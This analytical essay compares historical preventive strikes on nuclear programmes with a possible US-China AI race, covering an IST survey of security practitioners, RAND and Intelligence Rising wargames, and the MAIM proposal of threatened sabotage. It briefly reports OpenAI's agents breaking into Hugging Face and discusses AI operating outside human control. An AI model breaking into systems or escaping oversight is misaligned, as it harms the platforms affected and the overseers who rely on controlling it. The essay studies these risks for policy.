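When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, the United States had roughly 20,000 nuclear weapons and China had none. Even so, according to one adviser, Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the decade. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to show that his government considered using force to prevent one. Kennedy mused about an anonymous plane destroying China's few nuclear facilities. The CIA and the Pentagon considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. American diplomats tried to interest Moscow in joint action, but Khrushchev refused.

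The military planning began before anyone had worked out how much a Chinese bomb would matter. In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that China would remain cautious and that a bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. In April 1964 he compared four methods of attack:

- American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not do the job alone, and Washington could not hide its help.
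- The CIA had no agents in China who could carry out a ground attack.
- A 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan could do great damage but could not completely destroy a facility.

Johnson saw a real benefit in a successful attack, because India would lose its most immediate reason to build a bomb and Japan might never acquire one. But he thought an attack would delay China's nuclear program by only four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, and in the meantime it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

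He also doubted, with good reason, that the United States knew where all the targets were. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, so they focused mainly on a reactor. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade material by mid-January 1964. Johnson thought the plant might be impossible to complete. On 15 October, the day before China tested the bomb, CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months.

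A memorandum of September 1964, in Burr and Richelson's document collection *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), records that President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear facilities but were willing to approach Moscow again about joint action. The Soviets remained uninterested. The president was also weeks from an election and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War. Burr and Richelson cannot show that the president read Robert Johnson's studies, so it is unclear how much careful analysis contributed to the outcome.

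Burr and Richelson judge that an attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good. Kennedy had feared that China would use its bomb to menace its neighbours, but it did not, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The worry about proliferation was better founded, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Soviet Union refused to act against the Chinese programme in 1963 and 1964, but threatened it in August 1969 during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was serious.

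### What the strikes on Iraq and Iran achieved

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is widely seen as a success because Iraq still had no bomb a decade later. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower technical route but also prompted a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. That programme was badly run, yet within ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it. Strikes do not always backfire this way. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and there is no sign that Syria rebuilt it.

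Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, although American intelligence agencies believed that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not given the order to build a bomb. Just Security's *Why War Why Now* explains why that assessment did not prevent the attack. Israel expected Iran to rush to build a weapon as its network of allied militias fell apart, and the CIA director argued that Iran had so much highly enriched uranium that the lack of an order hardly mattered.

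NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reported that the first American assessment found the strikes had delayed the program by a few months. The White House called reports of the assessment "flat-out wrong". Later estimates were a little higher. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that US agencies thought Iran had been three to six months from a bomb before the strikes and nine months to a year away afterwards. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026 and paused with a truce on 7 April, did not change that estimate. American forces aimed mostly at conventional targets, and much of the uranium is probably too deep underground for their bombs to reach.

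These figures give the time Iran would need to build a bomb, counted from a decision to build one. The strikes added an estimated three to nine months, but as far as outsiders can tell, the actual delay has already been longer. In October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists may have caused further delay that the estimates don't include.

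The attacks that caused this delay also left the attackers knowing less about Iran's nuclear activities. The IAEA cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Its inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026.

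Iran's intentions have also become harder to read. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament have debated changing Iran's nuclear doctrine and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (2026) describes a move from "calculated latency", or staying close to a bomb without building one, to "calculated ambiguity". During the second war, Iran also showed that it could hurt its attackers without a bomb by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

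### Why states struck weak opponents

In each of these strikes, the attacker was the stronger side. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts believe it does, and it attacked countries that had none. The pattern supports Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The clearest example of an attack on a nuclear programme by a side that feared it was behind is the Allied sabotage of a heavy-water plant in Norway in 1943, when the Allies were already at war with Germany.

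The ability to hit back, with or without nuclear weapons, protected stronger targets. The Soviet Union had its army in Europe in the 1940s. China could have attacked Taiwan in 1964. When the United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994, the artillery within range of Seoul was a strong reason not to. Iraq, by contrast, had one conspicuous reactor in 1981 and was already fighting Iran.

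Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare. Governments also tend to strike where they expect to succeed, so the record probably makes preventive attacks look more effective than they would be against a large, well-defended country. An American strike on Chinese AI, or a Chinese strike on American AI, would be more like the attack on China's nuclear program that Washington rejected in 1964 than Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor.

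But nuclear weapons do not rule out smaller attacks. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in March 1969, and Perry World House (2026) notes that India launched air strikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025.

### How restraint grew

The superpowers became safer partly by changing their weapons. In the 1950s each relied on bombers at a limited number of airfields, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. The first American submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and both countries later put missiles in hardened silos. With this second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, a government could wait in a crisis. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes this stabilisation as a model for AI.

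Ideas about cooperation changed at about the same time. CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) credits Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin with the classic 1961 argument that enemies could use treaties and informal measures to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. The two sides did not have to trust or like each other, because both would gain.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States had several times as many long-range nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Even a ten-to-one advantage would not have made up for the damage if a few Soviet warheads had reached American cities. Many of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from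 Turkey.

Luck also played a part. American leaders did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had battlefield nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. American ships harassed a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo until another officer talked him out of it.

The first agreements followed quickly. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in August 1963. That month, with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Limits on long-range weapons took until 1972. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers and both sides could count launchers by satellite. The 1972 agreements restricted missile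 defences and froze the number of launchers, but they let each side put more warheads on each missile. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000 weapons.

Even this much restraint has been hard to maintain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House doubts that the arms control model built for two superpowers can adapt to three nuclear peers as China expands its forces.

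### What carries over to AI

Belfield and Ruhl warn that AI is especially prone to false alarms about a rival's lead. Software is harder to check than missiles, and they cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can easily fake progress. Rivals might then spend heavily to copy an ability that nobody has. Belfield and Ruhl want governments to gather more intelligence and examine it without alarmism before they race.

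The record supports the advice, though it does not show that rivals are usually weaker than they seem. American analysts overestimated Germany's bomb programme and the Soviet missile force, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years before the date the CIA considered most likely. They erred in both directions on China's first test. The Air Force expected it as early as 1961, while the CIA, on the eve of the explosion, still expected it to come later. Belfield and Ruhl described the United States and its allies in 2022 as well ahead in AI chips, research and talent. That is still true of chips, but Chinese developers have since come within months of the best American models.

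The long nuclear peace is also weaker evidence than it seems. Washington and Moscow both had the bomb for 42 years of the Cold War. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for all 42 years would have been 0.99^42, or about 66%. At 2% a year, it would have been 43%. The peace could therefore reflect a safe system or good luck in a dangerous one, and near misses such as the submarine off Cuba suggest that luck mattered. The evidence on superpower restraint also comes from essentially one rivalry.

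Truman could decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb because the government owned the programme. But competing private companies develop AI, so a president who wanted restraint would have to impose it on them. Perry World House accepts that private firms and rapid change are obstacles to agreements but considers them often overstated, because armed forces absorb technology slowly and commercial testing standards are already partly public, which makes it easier to write them into an agreement. This argument is persuasive for AI in nuclear command systems but less so for a laboratory whose models speed up its own research, because its lead could grow long before any army adopted the results.

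Time may be the biggest difference between the nuclear competition and the one over AI. The superpowers took 14 years from the first Soviet test to set up a hotline and 23 to limit their long-range missiles. The United States and China may not have that long with AI, as Miles Brundage fears.

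## What security practitioners believe and how players act in simulated crises

If a crisis over AI comes as quickly as Brundage fears, officials will face it with the beliefs they already hold. Surveys can record those beliefs, and tabletop exercises, in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis, give some idea of how officials might act on them.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, asking more than 70 questions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of the 111 people who completed the survey. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include former under secretaries, retired generals, intelligence leaders and senior National Security Council staff, so some have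 held the jobs whose holders would have to respond to a Chinese lead.

### AGI by 2032, perhaps without warning

The median respondent expects AGI in 2032, and 80% expect it by 2035. IST defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median date for superintelligence is 2038, though 20 respondents thought AI would never reach it.

These dates are much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050, even though that forecast was for an arguably easier target. The difference may come partly from who responded, since people who expect AGI soon are probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it.

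Of the security practitioners, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede AGI, 5% were very confident and 39% were sceptical. Several wrote that the government has no framework for deciding how to respond to a warning. Stokes's proposed exercise on when to intervene against a Chinese AGI programme would begin to provide one, but it would also get officials used to thinking about intervention.

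### More danger between Washington and Beijing

Three questions bear most directly on the rivalry with China and on restraint.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the US and China? | Increase it 54%, reduce it 7%, uncertain 27%, other 12% |
| How should one balance speed of AI development against safety? | Balanced 38%, towards safety 32%, towards speed 29% |
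| Should the US pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | Yes 61%, no 10%, uncertain 17%, the rest gave other answers |

Respondents who expect AI to make escalation more likely outnumber those who expect the opposite by almost eight to one. Most of the dozen or so who chose "other" wrote that the effect would depend on how states use AI, which country has the advantage, and how the balance changes over time. IST did not follow this up or ask respondents to compare a world in which China is ahead with one in which the United States is. The survey therefore can't show whether a rival's lead would make practitioners bolder or more careful.

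Security practitioners who see a higher risk of escalation do not necessarily expect a war. When IST asked how AI would reshape conflict, 32% of respondents were unsure, 23% chose new conflict between great powers, 19% chose more frequent regional conflicts and 15% expected no significant change.

The security practitioners surveyed worry about losing a technological lead, but they worry more about other dangers. When asked for the top threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Among the risks of military AI, they ranked decisions that move too fast for human commanders highest on average, followed by fully autonomous lethal systems and then enemy AI that erodes American superiority. These answers are closer to Brundage's fear of machines escalating a clash than to Aschenbrenner's fear of a decisive advantage.

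The answers about nuclear weapons show the same priorities. Of the 42 people who answered that part of the survey, 76% expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability. In their written answers, they most feared accidental nuclear use after a false warning or a misread signal. Some worried that a weaker state would build an automated retaliation system that would malfunction. They seem less worried about a disarming strike, which dominates the academic debate. That may be because they share Fearon's confidence in hidden forces, or because they have spent their careers around warning systems and know how those fail.

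They also tend to think AI favours attackers, at least for now. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 57% expected AI to favour attack over defence, as did 52% of the 25 who answered on chemical and biological weapons. By Jervis's reasoning, that sharpens the security dilemma. If practitioners in Beijing share these Americans' view, each side will find it hard to believe that the other's AI programme is defensive.

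### What they would do about it

IST describes opinion on speed and safety as slightly skewed toward caution, but the gap between 32% and 29% is only three or four people. The skew is clearer among those with strong views, since 12% strongly prioritise safety and 2% speed. Almost everyone else would accept some compromise.

IST also asked which kind of AI system developers should prioritise, with options that combined high or low autonomy with a general or narrow purpose. Only 10% of respondents chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general, as AGI would be. Respondents expect AGI in about six years, but few of them seem to want it, even though the two countries are racing to build it.

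The 61% in favour of arms control supported limits on how states use AI, which need not slow its development. A treaty on AI-enabled weapons could forbid machines from launching missiles and still leave both countries free to develop AGI as fast as they liked. Only the question on speed and safety bears directly on slower development. Some limits on use had very broad support: 96% said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% said AI should not start military actions that could lead to escalation between states.

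Respondents were less sure that agreements would work. They ranked international coordination last among ways to reduce catastrophic risk, behind measures such as model testing and technical safeguards. Some of those who gave qualified answers on arms control doubted that anyone could enforce it, and others wanted non-binding norms first. Yet respondents' greatest diplomatic concern was the lack of international norms for military AI.

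### Do they think the risk is already too high?

IST claims that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This figure combines answers to two separate questions. One asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% of respondents said at least 10%. The other asked what chance of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the wealth and power that come from leading in AI. The limit was below 1% for 35% of respondents and 5% or more for 26%, while 24% were too uncertain to name one.

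Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared the two answers that each person gave. Only 56 people had given a definite answer to both. Their percentages translate into these numbers:

- 25 people (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit;
- 9 people (16%) put both in the same range;
- 22 people (39%) put the risk in a lower range.

The 61% combines the first two groups. But the survey recorded ranges, not exact figures, so someone in the middle group might put the risk at 2% and the limit at 4%, and find the risk acceptable. A minority, 45%, clearly thought the risk too high. The 34 people in the first two groups are also less than a third of the whole sample. Even if IST had drawn the 56 at random from all practitioners, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 13 points either way.

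The survey's foreword nevertheless refers to "a majority of respondents", and according to the discussion of the results, most believe the risk already exceeds their own threshold. One of the survey's authors went further at the launch event, describing respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Their median estimate was 33%, which is frightening but too low to call them "very confident", and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%.

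A quarter of respondents, from a fairly hawkish profession, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and over a third would accept almost no such risk for the sake of leadership. Limits that low are roughly enough for a pause in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues. Someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe to win, rather than lose safely, regards losing as 1% as bad as catastrophe. In the model, evenly matched states that see defeat this way both pause. The 12% of respondents who would accept a risk of 20% or more could end up racing.

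The comparison is rough because IST asked about the benefits of leadership and did not mention the consequences of losing to China. Many people would probably accept more risk if the question named a rival and described what it might do with superintelligence. If so, they would accept more risk in a crisis, when their limits would matter, than they reported in a calm survey.

### Who answered, and who paid

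IST invited 350 people, mostly through its professional networks and the suggestions of earlier participants. About a third completed the survey, for which they received $150 each. All respondents were based in the United States, and 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The sample is therefore unlikely to include military officers who have never thought about AGI, though such people would far outnumber the specialists in a real crisis.

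The Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a moratorium, supported the survey and was IST's partner in the project. Under IST's policy, the authors alone are responsible for the analysis. Of the respondents, 29% lean towards speed, which suggests that the authors didn't simply recruit people who agree with the funder. The choice of questions may reflect the funder's interests more. The survey covers how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable for the sake of leadership, but it leaves out how much leadership the country should give up for safety, which would have shown more about restraint.

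The respondents' views may have changed since July. Mauro records that the survey opened soon after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The respondents also answered before METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Both the break-in and the estimate give them reason to expect AGI sooner and to trust it less.

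IST did not ask how far ahead they thought the United States was, although much of the theory depends on this perceived lead. Members of Congress took part in a war game about Taiwan the same month, and one of them, Representative Michael McCaul, said China was three to five months behind (Defense One, 2026). "That's not very long, in my judgment," he added. His figure is well below the six to nine months that most published estimates support. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who underestimates its lead in this way gives up precautions unnecessarily.

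### Two Moonshots

Unlike survey respondents, players in exercises have to recommend a course of action and defend it to others. In RAND's Day After AGI series, players discuss what the US government should do about a sudden crisis. They form a simulated Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the president on national security, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND has since run hundreds of such games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

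Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to the fear of a rival's lead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first turn, players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a threshold that it claims amounts to AGI. The players work out what this means for national security, discuss their staffs' options, and recommend a response to the president.

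Players often wanted to speed up American AI. They called for capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. None of these steps requires a company to skip a safety test, so they differ from the corner-cutting that the race models assume. They might still lead to corner-cutting later, because a company that has taken public money to beat China will find it harder to delay a release.

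Given the same news, the players disagreed about how much further to go. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended holding back China's AI or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

Players who thought that AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage similarly took more seriously the options that could help the United States but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is roughly what Mueller would predict, but the exercise can't show that the beliefs caused the choices. People who already favour a hard line against China may be quicker to believe in a decisive advantage.

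Players recognised that much depended on facts they didn't have, including whether China could meet its 12-month target and whether the American company had really reached AGI. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a durable advantage. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests such an assessment would be hard, since even with deep access to the company, its team could give only a wide range.

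Players in the game often recommended acceleration, while only 29% of IST's respondents lean towards speed. Fear of a Chinese programme may make cautious people hurry, but the gap could also arise because the two groups were different people and had different options. A player could call for more power stations without opposing safety, whereas the survey made respondents trade speed against safety.

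Two Moonshots also provides less evidence about reactions to a rival's lead than its title suggests. In the first turn, China has a plan and a budget but no AGI, and by the end an American company appears to be ahead. The players were reacting to the prospect of losing a lead their own side still held. Cyber Surprise, another scenario in RAND's series, gives China a sudden advantage, which is closer to the case that worries theorists. Comparing the two would still not isolate the effect of the lead, because the scenarios differ in many other ways.

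In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, states and others race to acquire biological weapons with the help of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten exercises with 119 participants. Most of the capabilities it proposes are for finding out what others are doing and for early warning: monitoring the spread of weapons, biological surveillance, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Players in Two Moonshots also wanted better information. Gathering it may be the only response to a rival's progress that hawks and doves agree on, since both need to know whether the threat is real.

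### When governments fall behind in a game

All the players in a Day After game are on the same side, so none of them retaliates. Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the race to advanced AI, typically has four opposing teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. Its developers published their conclusions in 2024, based on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years.

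Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in simulated crises, a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has grown over the years.

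This is the most direct evidence from any of these games that a rival's lead can make a player attack. It seems to conflict with Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader is more likely to attack. But "sometimes" could mean two of the 43 games or twenty, and without a rate for leading states, there is no way to tell which side attacks more often. Losing players also have a reason to attack that no real government has, because the game is about to end and a dramatic gamble makes the last hour more interesting without any real consequences.

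Sabotage and economic pressure didn't reliably bring safety either. The facilitators found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the game world less stable. They also saw players compete for researchers, data and computing power. A government that falls behind in such a game may therefore attack partly because milder measures have failed to close the gap and have made its rival more hostile.

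Players in Intelligence Rising repeatedly make agreements and have trouble keeping them. Across these games, players who fear a rival's progress mostly speed up, though some try to negotiate and a few attack. The side that is behind rarely chooses caution. This fits fairly well with what theory predicts for a close follower, though the games were not designed to test it.

### How far to trust a game

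The people who run these exercises make modest claims about what the results prove. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. War on the Rocks argues that when a game is played only once or twice, how and why players reach their decisions matters as much as what they decide. The debrief is therefore as important as the final vote. By that standard, the link between players' beliefs and their recommendations is the best evidence from Two Moonshots, and a count of how many players chose each option would be the least useful.

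A handful of games will usually miss rare but disastrous choices, which are the ones that matter most in a nuclear crisis. If no team in six runs recommended sabotage, the true rate among similar teams could still be as high as 39%, because at that rate six teams in a row would avoid sabotage about 5% of the time.

Designers also influence the result, often without meaning to. In Two Moonshots, the 12-month deadline creates urgency, and the staffs' options suggest which responses are reasonable. In the Paris simulation that Time described, the moderator, not anyone playing a Chinese leader, introduced the higher odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk as well as explore possible futures, and it starts from conditions that resemble a race, so when players race, it is partly because of the game's design.

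Some organisers decide the players' attitudes in advance. In one version of a tabletop exercise about AI futures, the US government is unusually alarmed about AI and leads an international agreement to pause it. In another, the Chinese government is the alarmed one, and considers both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. These games are useful for exploring what a frightened but competent government could achieve, but they can't show how frightened real governments are, because the organisers chose the level of fear.

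Players also know that nobody will die. This could make them more reckless than real officials, who would have to live with the results, or it could make them calmer, without the fear that drives bad decisions. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A two-hour game leaves out exhaustion, domestic politics and the weeks of argument between departments that slow real decisions, but it does reproduce the shortage of time, which worries Brundage most.

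The hardest gap to fill is evidence of how Chinese leaders think and would act. IST surveyed only people in the United States, and a simulated Principals Committee makes decisions for the US government. War on the Rocks notes that players' careers and cultures shape their tolerance for risk, so an American playing a Chinese leader can only guess what that leader would do. American players may project their own belief in AGI onto Chinese leaders who, on the public evidence, talk about it much less. They may also underestimate how threatening an American lead looks to a ruling party that fears for its survival.

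RAND has shown that its method works outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. The games simulated criminal misuse of AI rather than a rival's lead. A joint game with American and Chinese players about a sudden breakthrough would be more informative, though each side would have reason to hide how it would really react.

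Better experiments are possible even with American players. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes experimental crisis games in which experienced security professionals received different information. Organisers could use the same design to test the effect of a lead by running two versions of a scenario that differ only in whether China is six months ahead or six months behind.

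If half the teams recommended an aggressive response when China was ahead and 30% did so when it was behind, organisers would need to run about 93 games of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take a lot of officials' time, but RAND has already run hundreds of these games.

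## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In simulated AI races, players who fall behind sometimes attack the leader. The best-known proposal for keeping the real competition safe tries to use the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. If every government expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI, none should find the attempt worth making.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called this idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. The name echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. MAIM is meant to make states show restraint by developing AI more slowly, but it relies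 on their threatening to abandon another kind of restraint and attack a rival's AI programme.

### From espionage to missiles

The threat applies to AI projects that could upset the balance of power. The clearest example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems would design their own successors without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from today's AI-assisted research.

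Such a project would alarm other states for two reasons. Its owner might gain weapons that nobody could counter, or its developers might lose control of a system that endangered everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to object because of the second risk. A promise not to exploit a lead would ease only the first fear.

The response would climb a ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
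2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the project without revealing who is responsible.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project or on facilities it depends on.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, as a last resort.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Escalating in steps gives the target a chance to back down before each harsher measure and lets the attacker find out whether a milder one is enough.

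Hendrycks and his co-authors know that this could go badly wrong, so they propose measures to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspectors, perhaps with the help of AI, would distinguish dangerous projects from those that only run chatbots. States would also avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance.

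Under MAIM, a government deliberately leaves some of its most valuable computers open to attack. The 1972 limits on missile defences are a precedent, because they left American and Soviet cities exposed.

### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the world, because great powers can spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects and have strong reasons to do so. They also advise governments to build on this situation and make it more stable. A reader could accept the description but reject the advice. For example, someone who expects Chinese sabotage might want to fortify American data centres and threaten massive retaliation.

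Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the original proposal blurred the two. Oscar Delaney later separated them in a review for IAPS. He broke the descriptive claim into three steps, with China trying to stop an American project, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: 70%.
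- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the result depends heavily on what counts as an attack. A reader commenting on the IAPS review gave the first step 90% and the last 70%, but split the middle step, giving milder sabotage about 95% and direct strikes only 20%. Those estimates multiply to about 60% for a quiet campaign of cyberattacks and about 13% for open strikes.

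The descriptive claim is most believable for the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already exist to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so they hardly need a theory of superintelligence to start. There is much less evidence for the higher rungs. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist and one of MAIM's main critics, sees little sign that either government expects a sudden moment of strategic defeat, as he writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from early 2026.

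The recommendation depends on values as well as predictions. In Delaney's analysis, people should reject MAIM if they think it makes nuclear war likely and that such a war would be extremely bad. People who think developers need years of extra time to make superintelligence safe may accept that risk in return for a slowdown. The choice also depends on how much worse, or better, a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated.

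These preferences lead to opposite policies on data centres. Supporters of MAIM would build them in remote places and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, while supporters of an American race would disperse and harden them. Both groups have reason to fund research on verification, which would make an agreement possible if leaders later wanted one.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

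MAIM borrows much of its appeal from MAD, but the two work differently.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Threatened sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the forbidden act visible? | Yes. Satellites and radar detect missile launches within minutes | Partly. Outsiders can see data centres but not what the chips are doing |
| Is the red line clear? | Yes. It is a nuclear attack | No. It is a judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
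| Is the response quick and certain? | Surviving weapons can reach their targets quickly, and some almost certainly will | Sabotage may take months and may fail |
| What does the threat fall on? | A whole society | An AI project, at least at first |
| Does striking first pay? | No, if the victim can retaliate | Sometimes, because the strike is how a state stops its rival |

The fourth row partly favours MAIM. Few people would believe a threat to destroy cities over a training run, but many would believe a threat to hack it. But a government may be willing to lose a project even though it would never risk losing its cities.

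Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD on seven conditions and find that it falls short or is doubtful on all of them. Besides the points in the table, they mention that victims of a cyberattack may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since sabotage can spoil a project whoever carries it out. This is a good reply about stopping the project, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn the target that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage can't do that very well, especially if the target's engineers mistake it for a bug.

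Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with the American effort to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. The mechanism is closer, because both rely on attacking a project before it is finished. (Most such attacks would usually be called preventive, although Hendrycks and Khoja call them preemptive.) But the comparison is discouraging for MAIM, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the attackers knew less about its programme after bombing it.

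Mazarr's objection concerns the last row of the table. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to carry out a first strike. MAIM also encourages a final sprint, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack.

A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article concedes that poor visibility and unreliable sabotage make it less stable than MAD. A less stable form of deterrence might still be better than none, but MAIM then needs a justification that doesn't rely on the nuclear record.

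### Can rivals see what they are supposed to stop?

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons to doubt it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who studies government secrecy, argues that:

- the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, may say little about progress that comes from better algorithms;
- a breakthrough may happen faster than spies can report it;
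- many laboratories at many sites are doing the work;
- spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it, and so creates tension of its own.

His example of a missed advance is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised officials in two American administrations. A state that misses such an advance might let its rival win. It might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and concluding that China is racing to build superintelligence.

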